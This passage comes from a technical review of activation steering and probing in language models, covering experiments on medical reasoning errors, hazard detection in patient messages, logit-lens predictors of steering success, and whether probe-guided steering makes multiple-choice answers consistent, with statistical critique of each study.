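At the lower temperature the model answers most of the "overthinking" questions correctly, which leaves few such errors to fix. Liu therefore repeated the test at temperature 0.8 on 300 questions, taking the majority answer of three solutions. Steering corrected 29 wrong answers and made 49 correct ones wrong, so a shortage of errors doesn't explain why steering failed.

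Results were similar elsewhere. Nine configurations on Qwen2.5 7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. On 300 science questions from MMLU, steering with the mean difference for the detected kind of error did not change accuracy, and steering with the shared direction lowered it by 7 points. To check that the code worked, Liu used it to steer the model toward refusing requests, and refusals on 50 borderline prompts rose from 4 to 9 in the best setting. The code can therefore change behaviour, but making a model refuse is much easier than repairing a chain of reasoning.

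The best result came from an adapter, a small neural network f that computes a separate change for each hidden state:

h′ = h + f(h)

Liu trained f to move the hidden states of overthinking errors toward the average for correct solutions, while leaving those of correct solutions mostly unchanged. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 69.7%, as steering corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct ones wrong (p = 0.025). This is modest evidence, and another unsteered run in the same paper, with slightly different tokenisation, reached 68.9%.

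Liu takes the gain as a sign that nonlinear methods can do what linear ones can't. But the adapter differs from the other 29 configurations both in being nonlinear and in tailoring the change to each hidden state. KAPPA tailors the change with a linear formula plus a constant, and Liu didn't test a method of that type.

### Missed hazards in patient messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to read patient messages and notes and decide whether anything required action. Physicians had identified hazards in 144 of the 400 cases. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered in free text, and a keyword search determined whether it had flagged a hazard. By this measure, the model flagged 65 of the 144 hazardous cases (45% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 40 of the other 256.

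A linear probe on the model's hidden states, averaged over the prompt, separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The probe was right on 96% of the cases and the model on 70%, a gap of 26 points. Basu and colleagues instead report a 53-point gap between knowledge and action, which they get by subtracting the model's 45% sensitivity from the probe's 98% AUROC. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison, because sensitivity depends on a cut-off and AUROC doesn't, so one can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other. A model that scored every hazard above every harmless case but flagged only the 65 highest-scoring cases would have an AUROC of 1 and a sensitivity of 45%.

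Even the 26-point figure is probably too high. The keyword search looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not count advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the model's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%, so the model may have caught about 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed.

The probe's AUROC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, where the model has done little processing, so the wording of the cases must reveal a lot about which ones are hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that only recognised whether a case was written by the physician or was a real message would be right on 80% of the cases, with an AUROC of 0.83. The probe made only about 15 errors in 400, so it must also distinguish hazards from harmless cases within each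 source. It is unclear how much of that comes from the model's understanding of medicine.

Basu and colleagues tried several interventions. One used Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of 33,732 named concepts whose values a user can override. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features, ideally with only a few active at a time. A researcher can then set the values of chosen features. The other interventions in the table add a mean difference to Qwen's hidden states, which is the average for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones.

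| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, mean difference at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, mean difference at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
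| Qwen, mean difference at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The strongest push raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80, or from 45% to 56%. A random direction at half the strength did more harm than good, which suggests that the effect is real, although there was no random control at full strength. But Basu and colleagues calculated the mean difference from the same hazards on which they tested it. They also report its effect only on hazards, and a push toward flagging problems may well have produced more false alarms. Some of the corrections may just be changes of phrasing that matched the keyword search.

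The autoencoder result is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to alter any answer.

None of these experiments pushed the model along the probe's own direction. The cosine between the mean difference at layer 23 and the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases was 0.50. Steering therefore tested the difference between detected and missed hazards, which overlaps only partly with the difference between hazards and harmless cases.

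### A model that runs its layers four times

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The main task was a set of artificial logic questions answered True, False or Unknown. A probe predicted whether the model's eventual answer would be correct from the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of a solution, using only solutions in which the model had not yet stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own words.

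Part of this signal reflects the difficulty of the question. On a second set of harder questions, the confidence measures combined with simple facts such as prompt length did about as well as the probe (0.681 against 0.683). But the probe also ranked the correct solution above the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs of solutions to the same question, where difficulty is identical.

Kirin then tried to use such signals to improve what the model wrote. The attempts included steering along directions taken from probes, branching off from altered hidden states, running more loops on questions that seemed hard, and training a small adapter. None worked. Kirin limits this conclusion to the methods, strengths and sample sizes tried, so the result is weaker evidence than a large test with a narrow confidence interval.

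### Overlap with what the model needs

One explanation for these failures is that the direction a probe finds also carries information the model needs for the task. Steering would then disturb the reasoning it was supposed to repair. Liu supports this with a measure called the specificity ratio. Let v be the mean difference for one kind of error and u the average direction over all kinds, both scaled to length one. Then

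specificity = ‖v − (vᵀu) u‖²

This measure is the share of v's squared length that lies outside the shared direction. It averaged 0.119 in Llama, so on average 88% of the squared length lies along the direction common to all the errors. The direction for refusal, which Liu could steer, scored 0.999.

That contrast is less informative than it looks. The shared direction is an average of the error directions, without refusal, and almost any unrelated direction would score close to 1. A random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions has an expected score of 0.9998, and nobody would expect it to be useful for steering. When Liu included refusal in the average, refusal's score fell to 0.851 and overthinking's rose to 0.335. The ratio shows that the errors resemble one another, but it doesn't show whether the model needs the direction they share.

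Erasure tests this more directly. Liu took the overthinking direction d, scaled to length one, and removed it from the hidden states at layer 16:

h′ = h − (dᵀh) d

Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, as 131 wrong answers became right and 177 right answers became wrong. On a subset of 300 questions, it fell by 3.9 points, while removing ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average and never lowered it by more than 2.0. A variant that first adjusted for the spread within each class lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance.

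The random directions may not be a fair control, though. A random direction typically accounts for only about 1/64 of the length of a hidden state with 4,096 entries, so removing it changes little. A direction computed from real differences between hidden states could account for much more, and removing it would then disturb the state more, whatever the direction represents. Random directions scaled to cause an equally large change would settle this.

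Liu acknowledges that the damage, if specific, still has two possible causes. The direction may mix a signal about errors with something else the model needs, or it may itself be part of correct reasoning. For example, it might track how readily the model reconsiders a diagnosis. Too much reconsidering would spoil some answers and too little would spoil others, so both adding to the direction and removing it could lower accuracy. The experiments can't distinguish between the two causes.

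### Signals that appear while the model writes

Steering may also fail because of timing. If an error can be detected in the hidden states only after the model has made it, a direction computed from finished solutions may come too late to help. Liu found that a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4% at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Liu compares this with 71.6% at the end of the solution, but the matching figure there is 62.3%, so the rise is about 8 points, not 17.

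It is also doubtful that this rise tracks when the reasoning fails. Every wrong solution to a question gets the "overthinking" label if the model solved that question in at least six of ten attempts. Among wrong solutions, the label therefore depends on the question, not on where the reasoning went wrong. The probe may just be better at identifying easy questions after the model has written a few hundred words about them.

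There is better evidence that directions change as the model writes. The mean differences computed at the end of the prompt were nearly perpendicular to those computed at the end of the solution, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.17. Liu also tried steering only when a correctness probe predicted a wrong answer. This probe had been trained on last tokens. Partway through solutions, it put the model's chance of being right below 50% at 93% of the tokens, although the model was right on 60% of the 300 questions. Steering at every token lowered accuracy on these questions by 8 points. The four selective versions changed it by −3.0 to +2.7 points, and none of these changes was significant.

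Timing can't account for all the failures. The probe that Basu and colleagues trained used only the prompt, so its information was present before Qwen began to write. Yet under the strongest steering, Qwen still missed 60 of the 79 hazards it had missed without steering. In Kirin's model, too, some information about the outcome was present within 48 tokens. But Kirin's steering directions came from probes in earlier work on the model, so those experiments don't show what steering along the early signal would do.

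### Directions that do not point at an answer

A direction could be easy for a probe to find and still have little influence on the model's scores for the next token. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests this idea with the logit lens, the technique that Halawi and colleagues used to see what a model would answer partway through its layers. For N prompts with correct answers t₁ to t_N, the measure at layer l is

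A(l) = share of prompts i for which argmax [W_U · LN(h_l,i)] = tᵢ

In other words, it is the accuracy the model would have if it stopped at layer l and answered immediately.

Billa built 25 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia, and could use 24 of them for steering. The steering direction was the mean difference between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. Billa added it to prompts with the second answer and measured how much the probability of the first answer rose. In the five models tested, the rank correlation across sets between the highest value of A at any layer and the largest rise in probability ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

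The accuracy of trained probes did not predict where steering would work. In Gemma 2 2B, the probes classified the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the best layer for steering.

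The measure does not always predict whether steering works. For even and odd numbers in Gemma, A reached 0.27, but steering did almost nothing. When Billa passed the steering direction through the output matrix, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd".

Several things limit what this says about correcting errors.

- Many of the sets have values near zero on both measures, which makes the correlation look stronger. Among those with A above 0.1, it drops to about 0.5 in the two models with two to three billion parameters that showed the largest fall, but stays at 0.84 or more in the other three. These figures rest on 9 to 14 sets per model.
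- The answers are single tokens, because the logit lens scores one token at a time. Billa proposes ways to extend the measure to longer answers but has not tested them systematically.
- Success means that the model gives the answer the researcher chose, right or wrong. In one demonstration a steered model completed "The capital of England is" with "Paris". That is control over the output, and correcting an error also requires choosing the right answer.
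- The measure is lowest where correction would be needed. On prompts that Gemma answered incorrectly, A was between 0.00 and 0.17 at the best layers, compared with 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts it answered correctly. This is partly unavoidable, since the hidden state in late layers is close to producing the model's actual output.

Steering can't always require alignment with the output at the layer where the vector is added, either. In four transformer models, Billa found that A stays at zero through roughly the first three quarters of the layers. But contrastive activation addition most affected Llama 2's choice of answers around layers 13 to 15, well before that point. Later layers can evidently convert some directions into an effect on the answer.

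Liu adapts the measure to the medical questions and finds that the overthinking direction, passed through the output matrix, maps to unrelated tokens such as "Knight". This is unsurprising, because no word in the vocabulary stands for "a question I usually get right". Liu also contrasts a "logit-lens accuracy" of 58.6% with a probe accuracy of 81.5%. The first figure measures how well a single direction separates overthinking from other errors, and the second measures how well the probe separates overthinking from correct solutions. Neither measures whether the logit lens finds the right answer, as Billa did. Poor alignment with the output may well be part of the problem in long answers, but so far the evidence comes from one-word completions.

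KAPPA fits this explanation fairly well because it steers along the prediction probe's directions, which are closer than random directions to the output matrix's directions for the answer symbols.

### Signals the model may not use

A probe might also detect something that accompanies errors without causing them. Kirin's logic questions may be an example. When one solution to a question was right and another wrong, the wrong one usually stated its answer earlier. The probe ranked 76% of pairs correctly when the wrong answer came first, but only 52% when the right answer came first. It may have detected that the model was about to answer quickly. If so, changing the hidden state to remove that signal wouldn't supply the missing steps of a proof.

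Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, propose a test for such cases. Instead of pushing a feature as far as it will go, they give it values that it takes on ordinary inputs. Take a pair of questions, one about a name the model knows and one about a name it doesn't, where the model more often declines to answer the second. They copy the feature's value from the second question into the first and calculate

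installation = (change in behaviour after copying) / (natural difference in behaviour)

If the model declined to answer 10% of questions about known names and 60% of those about unknown names, the gap would be 50 percentage points. If copying the feature's value from unknown-name questions into known-name questions then raised the 10% to 15%, the result would be 0.1, because copying closed 5 of those 50 points. Copying the value from known-name questions into unknown-name questions tests whether the model depends on the feature to decline.

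They applied this to a published feature of Gemma 2 2B that is active on unknown names. Pushing the model strongly along this feature makes it decline nearly every question about unknown names, but at its ordinary values the feature had little effect on how often the model declined. Mean differences between known and unknown names gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value in had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma it was the other way round. Che and Li point out that a weak effect from removal doesn't prove that the model doesn't use a feature, because other parts of the model may carry the same information.

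So a strong push can succeed even with a feature the model hardly uses, and Park and colleagues' main KAPPA experiments use pushes far larger than needed to match the two probes. No one has tried the copying test on KAPPA's directions or Liu's.

### How these tests differ from KAPPA's

The failures come from experiments that differ from KAPPA's in at least three respects at once.

| | KAPPA | Liu | Basu and colleagues |
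|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe's labels specify | The correct option | Whether a finished solution is right, or what kind of error it has | Whether a case contains a hazard |
| What the model has to produce | One symbol | Step-by-step reasoning, then a letter | Advice in free text |
| How the steering direction is set | Recalculated for every hidden state | Mostly one fixed direction, or one of three | One fixed direction |

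The labels matter because steering away from error, as MERA does, still requires the later layers to compute the right answer, whereas KAPPA's knowledge probe supplies one.

K-CAST, which adds or subtracts a steering vector depending on each hidden state, made Llama 3.2 3B more accurate with a vector that hadn't helped at any fixed strength tested. The model only had to judge whether an argument was valid, so a yes-or-no label fully specified the answer.

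The evidence on longer answers is more limited. KAPPA slightly lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K when the model wrote out its solutions, but those prompts no longer contained the options that the probes had learned to distinguish. Liu tried a fixed mean difference on 417 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, where KAPPA did well. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points from 48.9%, and none of the gains was significant. Park and colleagues' fixed vector raised accuracy by 5.6 points for the base version of the same model, on a larger test and with a layer chosen for its accuracy. The two results are compatible, since a test with 417 questions could easily miss a gain of a few points.

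Neither Liu nor Park and colleagues tested both kinds of steering on both kinds of answer. One could train a knowledge probe on MedQA and apply both KAPPA and a fixed vector when the model answers immediately, and again when it has finished reasoning and is about to give its letter. If KAPPA worked in both cases and the fixed vector in neither, the length of the reasoning would matter less than what the steering specifies.

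## Whether steering makes answers more consistent

Park and colleagues found that KAPPA usually raises agreement between the model's choice and the knowledge probe's. Consistency instead measures whether the model makes the same choice across several versions of one question, so a model can agree with the probe on every prompt and still be inconsistent. For example, if the probe picks Canberra when Canberra is option C but Sydney when Canberra is option A, a model that always agrees with the probe will do the same.

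### Five kinds of consistency

| What changes | Example | Simple measure |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | Canberra moves from third place to first | Flip rate: the share of questions on which the model picks different cities in different orders |
| Symbols | A, B, C, D become 1, 2, 3, 4 | Share of questions on which it picks the same city with both sets |
| Wording | "What is the capital of Australia?" becomes "Which city is Australia's capital?" | Share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer |
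| Wrong options | Brisbane replaces Perth | Share of questions on which it is right with every set of options or wrong with every set |
| Format | The prompt has no options and the model writes its answer | Share of questions on which the written answer matches the option it picked |

The comparison has to use the text of the chosen option rather than its letter, because a model that outputs A in every order picks a different answer each time.

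Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measure the flip rate by rotating the options, so that each one appears once in every place. A single deviating answer makes a question count as flipping, so the rate rises with the number of orders. Where they tested all 24 orders of four options, it averaged 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations alone. Flip rates are therefore comparable only when they rest on the same number of versions. Pairwise consistency avoids this problem:

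C = (pairs of versions with the same answer) / (all pairs of versions)

Replacing the wrong options can change a model's answer without making the model inconsistent. If Brisbane replaces Perth and the model switches from Sydney to Brisbane, it may assign Brisbane a higher probability than Sydney. The measure in the table therefore counts only whether the answer is right. Someone has to match each written answer to an option, and some will match none.

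The other measures need no answer key, so a model that always answers "Sydney" gets a perfect score.

### Full agreement with lower consistency

In this invented example, the model always answers "Sydney" before steering, while the probe's choice depends on the order. Steering makes the model give the probe's choice every time.

| Order of the options | Model before steering | Probe | Model after steering |
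|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra, Perth | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Perth, Melbourne, Sydney, Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |
| Canberra, Perth, Melbourne, Sydney | Sydney | Sydney | Sydney |
| Sydney, Canberra, Perth, Melbourne | Sydney | Canberra | Canberra |

Steering raises agreement from 25% to 100% and accuracy from 0% to 75%, but it makes the answers less consistent with each other. The four answers form six pairs. All six matched before steering and only three match afterward, so pairwise consistency falls from 100% to 50%.

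A real probe's choice can depend on the order of the options too. Park and colleagues trained theirs on several orderings of each question's options, which favours a probe that picks the correct text wherever it appears. But when the probe gets a question wrong, the training doesn't push it to pick the same wrong option every time. New option symbols could also disrupt its choices, since Wong and colleagues found that probes near the answer track the options' letters rather than their positions.

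Agreement does limit how far the model's consistency can differ from the probe's. If both prompts in a pair show agreement, the model's two answers match exactly when the probe's do. Only pairs with at least one disagreement can differ, and their share is at most twice the rate of disagreement:

|C_model − C_probe| ≤ 2 × (1 − agreement)

For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, changing six layers brought the steered model's agreement with its probe to 77.6%, so their consistency could differ by up to 45 percentage points. If the probe were consistent on 90% of pairs, the steered model could be consistent on as few as 45%. On BBQ-Religion, changing one layer brought Qwen2.5 7B to 99.4% agreement, so the difference can be at most 1.2 points, but nobody has reported how consistent that probe is.

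### What KAPPA's tests measured

Park and colleagues built ten test sets for each of two benchmarks, drawing new wrong options for each set. They applied KAPPA to every set without retraining the probes. The table gives the mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across the ten sets in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | Unchanged | KAPPA, 1 layer | KAPPA, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
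| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.4 (1.5) | 67.4 (2.1) | 73.7 (2.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBH-Algorithmic | 44.6 (1.3) | 49.0 (1.4) | 49.2 (1.8) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 59.9 (1.6) | 61.7 (1.6) | 64.7 (1.6) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBH-Algorithmic | 51.7 (1.3) | 51.9 (1.4) | 53.9 (1.9) |

KAPPA was significantly better than the unchanged model in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Qwen on BBH-Algorithmic with one layer changed (p = 0.105). This is good evidence that the gains in accuracy don't depend on which wrong options happened to be drawn.

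Park and colleagues also cite the small standard deviations, 1.3 to 2.5 points, as a sign of robustness. But the 1.3 is for the unchanged model, and KAPPA's standard deviation is larger in six of the eight comparisons. Ten test sets give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the increase may be due to chance, but there is no sign that steering made accuracy less sensitive to the wrong options.

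A stable average can also hide unstable answers, because changes on different questions cancel out. Suppose the steered Llama had a 73.7% chance of getting each of the 276 TruthfulQA questions right, drawn independently for every new test set, with the same result in all eight orders of the options. Its success on a question in one set would then reveal nothing about its success in the next. The standard deviation of its accuracy would still be only

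√(0.737 × 0.263 / 276) = 2.7 points

which is close to the 2.5 points measured. The real answers may be much more stable than this, but the standard deviation can't show it.

Average accuracy says just as little about reordering. With six layers changed, Llama scored 73.5% in the main TruthfulQA test. It could have reached about that figure by answering roughly three quarters of the questions correctly in every order and repeating one wrong answer on the rest, for a flip rate of zero. It could also have answered every question correctly in about six of the eight orders, for a flip rate of 100%. Ok and colleagues give the general limit. Every flipping question has at least one wrong answer, so with n orders

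flip rate ≤ n × (1 − accuracy)

With eight orders, accuracy has to exceed 93.75% before this limit guarantees a flip rate below 50%.

Some indirect evidence suggests that KAPPA may reduce flips. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models had lower flip rates, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But that correlation compares different unsteered models, and raising one model's accuracy by steering may not lower its flip rate.

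There is less evidence on symbols. Transferring probes from TruthfulQA to BBQ-Age changed the questions as well as the symbols, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps its answer when only the symbols change.

The published accuracies set a lower limit on how often changing the question format changes whether the model answers correctly. Without steering, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 43.8 points higher when the prompt had no answer options. If both tests used the same questions, the model must have been right in one format and wrong in the other in at least 43.8% of the comparisons. With KAPPA at one layer, the lower limit is 41.1%. The true figures could be higher in both cases, so steering may have had no effect on consistency between formats.

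### Why a lower bias score can leave answers unstable

Many methods for making answers depend less on the order of the options target selection bias, the preference for particular letters or positions. Ok and colleagues cite two that edit the network. One prunes "bias nodes", and the other, UniBias, intervenes on attention heads and feed-forward vectors. Researchers often compare such methods by how unevenly the answers are spread over the letters, but this measure mixes two different things.

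If the options rotate through every place, a question whose answer stays on the same text contributes one answer to each letter. Only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. Ok and colleagues derive from this that

spread over all answers = flip rate × spread over the flipping questions' answers

where "spread" means the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Suppose 40% of one model's questions flip, and the answers to those questions fall on A, B, C and D in shares of 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. Their spread is 7.1 points, so the overall score is 2.8. A second model flips on 20% of the questions, with shares of 45%, 25%, 25% and 5%. Their spread is 14.1 points, and the overall score is again 2.8, although the first model changes its answer on twice as many questions.

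Ok and colleagues compared two ways of correcting a model's output probabilities. The first, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, divides each letter's probability by an estimate of the model's general preference for that letter. It evened out the model's use of the letters but left the flip rate almost unchanged. The second runs each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities. It removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order also rose by 6.2 points. Much of the added consistency therefore came from repeating the same wrong answer.

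A fixed steering vector that only offsets a preference for the letter A would resemble the division by letter preferences, because both make the same correction on every question. It would probably do more to even out how often the model picks each letter than to make individual answers more consistent, but these experiments didn't include steering.

### Moving the correct answer in generated questions

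Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, steered models that write multiple-choice questions. Such models also favour certain positions for the correct answer. Llama models often put it at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and nearly all the models tested used D too rarely. A small neural network could predict the position better than chance from the hidden states of the question, before the model had written any options.

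Tang and colleagues took 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B had put the correct answer at A, and tried to move it to B. They added a vector to the hidden state of one token near the end of the question and let the model continue from there. The difference between the mean hidden states for questions with the answer at B and those with it at A worked best. At layer 13 it moved 22.2% of the answers to B, compared with 8–10% for random vectors of the same length, so its direction matters. Probe directions moved at most about 17% to B when added at the question's final token. When added one token earlier, they moved more answers to C and D than the mean difference did.

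Steering also sometimes changed the question. "What is the world's largest desert?" became "What is the largest continent?", with the correct answer, Asia, at B. Another question became the ungrammatical "process by which cells become divide and form new tissues". Tang and colleagues found other cases where the options no longer fitted the question or the marked answer was wrong. Counting only the answer's position would score such cases as successes if the answer was at B.

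The model writes a new question after steering, so the experiment doesn't test whether it gives the same answer to a fixed question. Tang and colleagues found that simply asking for a balanced distribution in the prompt also helped spread answers evenly. This worked well for larger models and those trained for reasoning, but smaller models still struggled.

### Making answers less sensitive to wording

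In *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Chen and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat give the same answer when an instruction was reworded, using a three-step method. For each of three classification tasks, GPT-4 wrote 30 versions of the instruction, 24 for building the method and six for testing it.

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in wording, and record whether its two answers match. Yang and colleagues used 250 pairs with matching answers and 250 without.
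2. For every attention head and feed-forward step, train a linear classifier to predict from its outputs on the two prompts whether the answers match. Keep the components with the most accurate classifiers.
3. Change each kept component's output z to z + 5b, where b is its average output on prompts from matching pairs minus its average over all prompts.

With equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, b is half the difference between the two groups' means, so the steering shift is 2.5 times that difference. Yang and colleagues report significant improvements in consistency and accuracy, including on tasks they didn't build the method for.

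Choosing components whose output predicts inconsistency assumes that those components cause it. But their output might predict inconsistency only because it reflects how hard the question is, since models change their answers more often on hard questions. The improvements suggest that steering helps, but they don't show that the selected components caused the inconsistency.

For the classification tasks, Yang and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, which is also based on averages. Suppose a model is 80% accurate with each of two wordings of a yes-or-no task. The standard deviation is zero, but if the model makes its errors on different questions, its answers differ on 40% of the questions. For written answers to trivia questions, the researchers used the average similarity between pairs of answers to the same question. None of their vectors comes from a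 knowledge probe, so the results can't show how KAPPA would affect consistency.

### An experiment that would measure it

No published study appears to have measured per-question consistency after steering toward a knowledge probe. Park and colleagues could provide part of the answer without running the model again if they kept the individual predictions. Their TruthfulQA test already contains each question in eight orders, so they could group the predictions by question and calculate flip rates for the unchanged model, the probe and the steered model.

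A fuller experiment would train the probes on one set of questions, symbols and wordings, and then present new questions in several versions:

- four rotations of the options;
- two sets of symbols, one of them new to the probes;
- several paraphrases;
- several draws of wrong options;
- a prompt without options.

Changing one feature at a time would show which kind of consistency improves. The steering study *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) provides a small precedent by presenting every scenario in both A/B and B/A order.

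For each question, the researcher would record whether the answer is correct in every version, wrong in the same way in every version, or different between versions. A lower flip rate would be an improvement only if most of the newly stable answers were correct. The comparison should also include the probe's flip rate, because if the steered model flips as often as the probe, its instability may come from the probe.

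The experiment would also need controls. Random pushes with the same side effects would show whether the direction matters. A majority vote over several orders of the options, without steering, would show whether steering beats a simple alternative. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) notes that such voting can remove the bias completely, but the number of runs required grows factorially, from 24 for four options to 120 for five. The paper therefore also proposes light fine-tuning, which needs only one run per question. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) also trains the model, rewarding consistent answers across different orders of the same question's options.

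Finally, the test needs enough questions, because the results from eight orderings of one question are not independent. If steering made 60 of 276 questions stable and 40 others unstable, the flip rate would fall by 7 percentage points, which would be barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.05).

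## Using the probe to choose, rank or withhold answers

A probe can also improve answers without changing any hidden states. A program can return the probe's choice instead of the model's, generate several answers and keep the one with the highest probe score, or withhold an answer if its score is low. These methods and steering need similar labelled examples, so steering is worth the extra work only if it gives better answers or works where the other methods can't.

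| Procedure | What the probe scores | Model runs per question | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return the probe's choice | The options in the prompt | 1, or part of one | Needs a list of options |
| Keep the best of N samples | Each finished answer | N | One of the samples has to be correct |
| Withhold low-scoring answers | One finished answer | 1 | Leaves some questions unanswered |
| Steer | The hidden state, if the method uses a probe while running | 1 | Can spoil correct answers |

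### Returning the probe's choice

To return the probe's choice, the program runs the model on the prompt, takes the hidden state at the probe's layer and computes one score per option. The run can stop at that layer, since the remaining layers are needed only for the model's own answer. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues show results for a probe at the 19th of 28 layers, so the program could skip about a third of the network. Returning the probe's choice requires only the knowledge probe, while their steering method, KAPPA, also requires a prediction probe, a choice of layers and a steering strength.

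The probe's choice is also more accurate than KAPPA's in most cases. Averaged over the six benchmarks with a large gap, its accuracy is 3.0 percentage points higher for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7 points higher for Qwen2.5 7B, even when KAPPA changes the number of layers that worked best on each benchmark. Most of this difference comes from TruthfulQA and BBQ-Age.

Whether the probe detects the model's knowledge or has learned regularities in the answer key matters a great deal for this use only if new questions lack those regularities. Steering with probes from another dataset seldom raised agreement much in Park and colleagues' tests, so a program would probably need a new probe for each kind of question. It would also need a validation set to check that the probe beats the model, because the probe doesn't for Llama 3.1 8B on the MMLU social sciences.

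### Keeping the best of several samples

When a model writes out its answer instead of picking from a list, sampling can supply candidates for the probe to score. The model answers the same question N times at a temperature above zero, so that its answers vary. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers scores each one, and the program returns the answer with the highest score. This procedure is called best-of-N. A majority vote also takes N runs but needs no probe, because it returns the most common answer.

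Suppose a model answers "Sydney" three times, with probe scores of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35, and "Canberra" twice, with scores of 0.80 and 0.60. The vote returns Sydney and best-of-N returns Canberra. A program could also add up the scores for each answer, which gives 1.30 for Sydney and 1.40 for Canberra.

Liu compared best-of-N with the vote on the 1,273 medical test questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

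| Samples | Majority vote | Best-of-N by probe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 71.3 |
| 10 | 72.7 | 70.7 |

With ten samples, the vote gained 7.4 points over a single answer and the probe gained 5.3. None of Liu's fixed steering configurations gave a reliable gain. The differences between the vote and the probe could be due to chance, both at three samples (p = 0.17) and at ten (p = 0.053).

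The vote improves as the number of samples grows, but the probe hardly does. A likely reason is that each additional wrong solution may get the highest score by accident. In a vote, such accidents tend to cancel out.

Liu also reports that at least one of the ten samples was correct on 94.2% of the questions. Much of the gap between this figure and the accuracy achieved with the probe may come from lucky guesses that no probe could recognise as correct, since ten random guesses among the five options, A to E, would include the correct one 89% of the time.

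The probe did better than the vote when Orgad and colleagues chose among 30 answers from Mistral 7B Instruct. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the first column of figures is for the model's answer when it always takes the most probable token.

| Task | Single answer | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mathematics questions | 55 | 57 | 70 |
| WinoBias (whom a pronoun refers to) | 77 | 77 | 79 |

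The probe's advantage comes from questions where correct answers were not a majority of the samples. On TriviaQA questions where most but not all samples were correct, the vote did better, and was right 99% of the time compared with 89% for the probe.

### Correct answers that the model almost never generates

Gekhman and colleagues tested ranking with far more samples. For each question, they returned the answer with the highest probe score among the 1,000 they had sampled. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

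| Answer returned | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer, always taking the most probable token | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common of 1,000 samples | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score of 1,000 samples | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| The same, with the correct answer added if missing | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

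Gekhman and colleagues report that the probe improves on the single answer by 12% in relative terms. The absolute gain is 2.5 points, and the probe beats the simpler rule of returning the most probable sample by only 1.4 points. The comparison also omits P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct, although it was the best of their output-based scores.

The last row shows a much larger gain that sampling couldn't reach. The probe would have picked the correct answer on another 8% of the questions if the model had generated it at all. If a model generates the correct answer with probability p, then N samples include it with probability

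1 − (1 − p)^N

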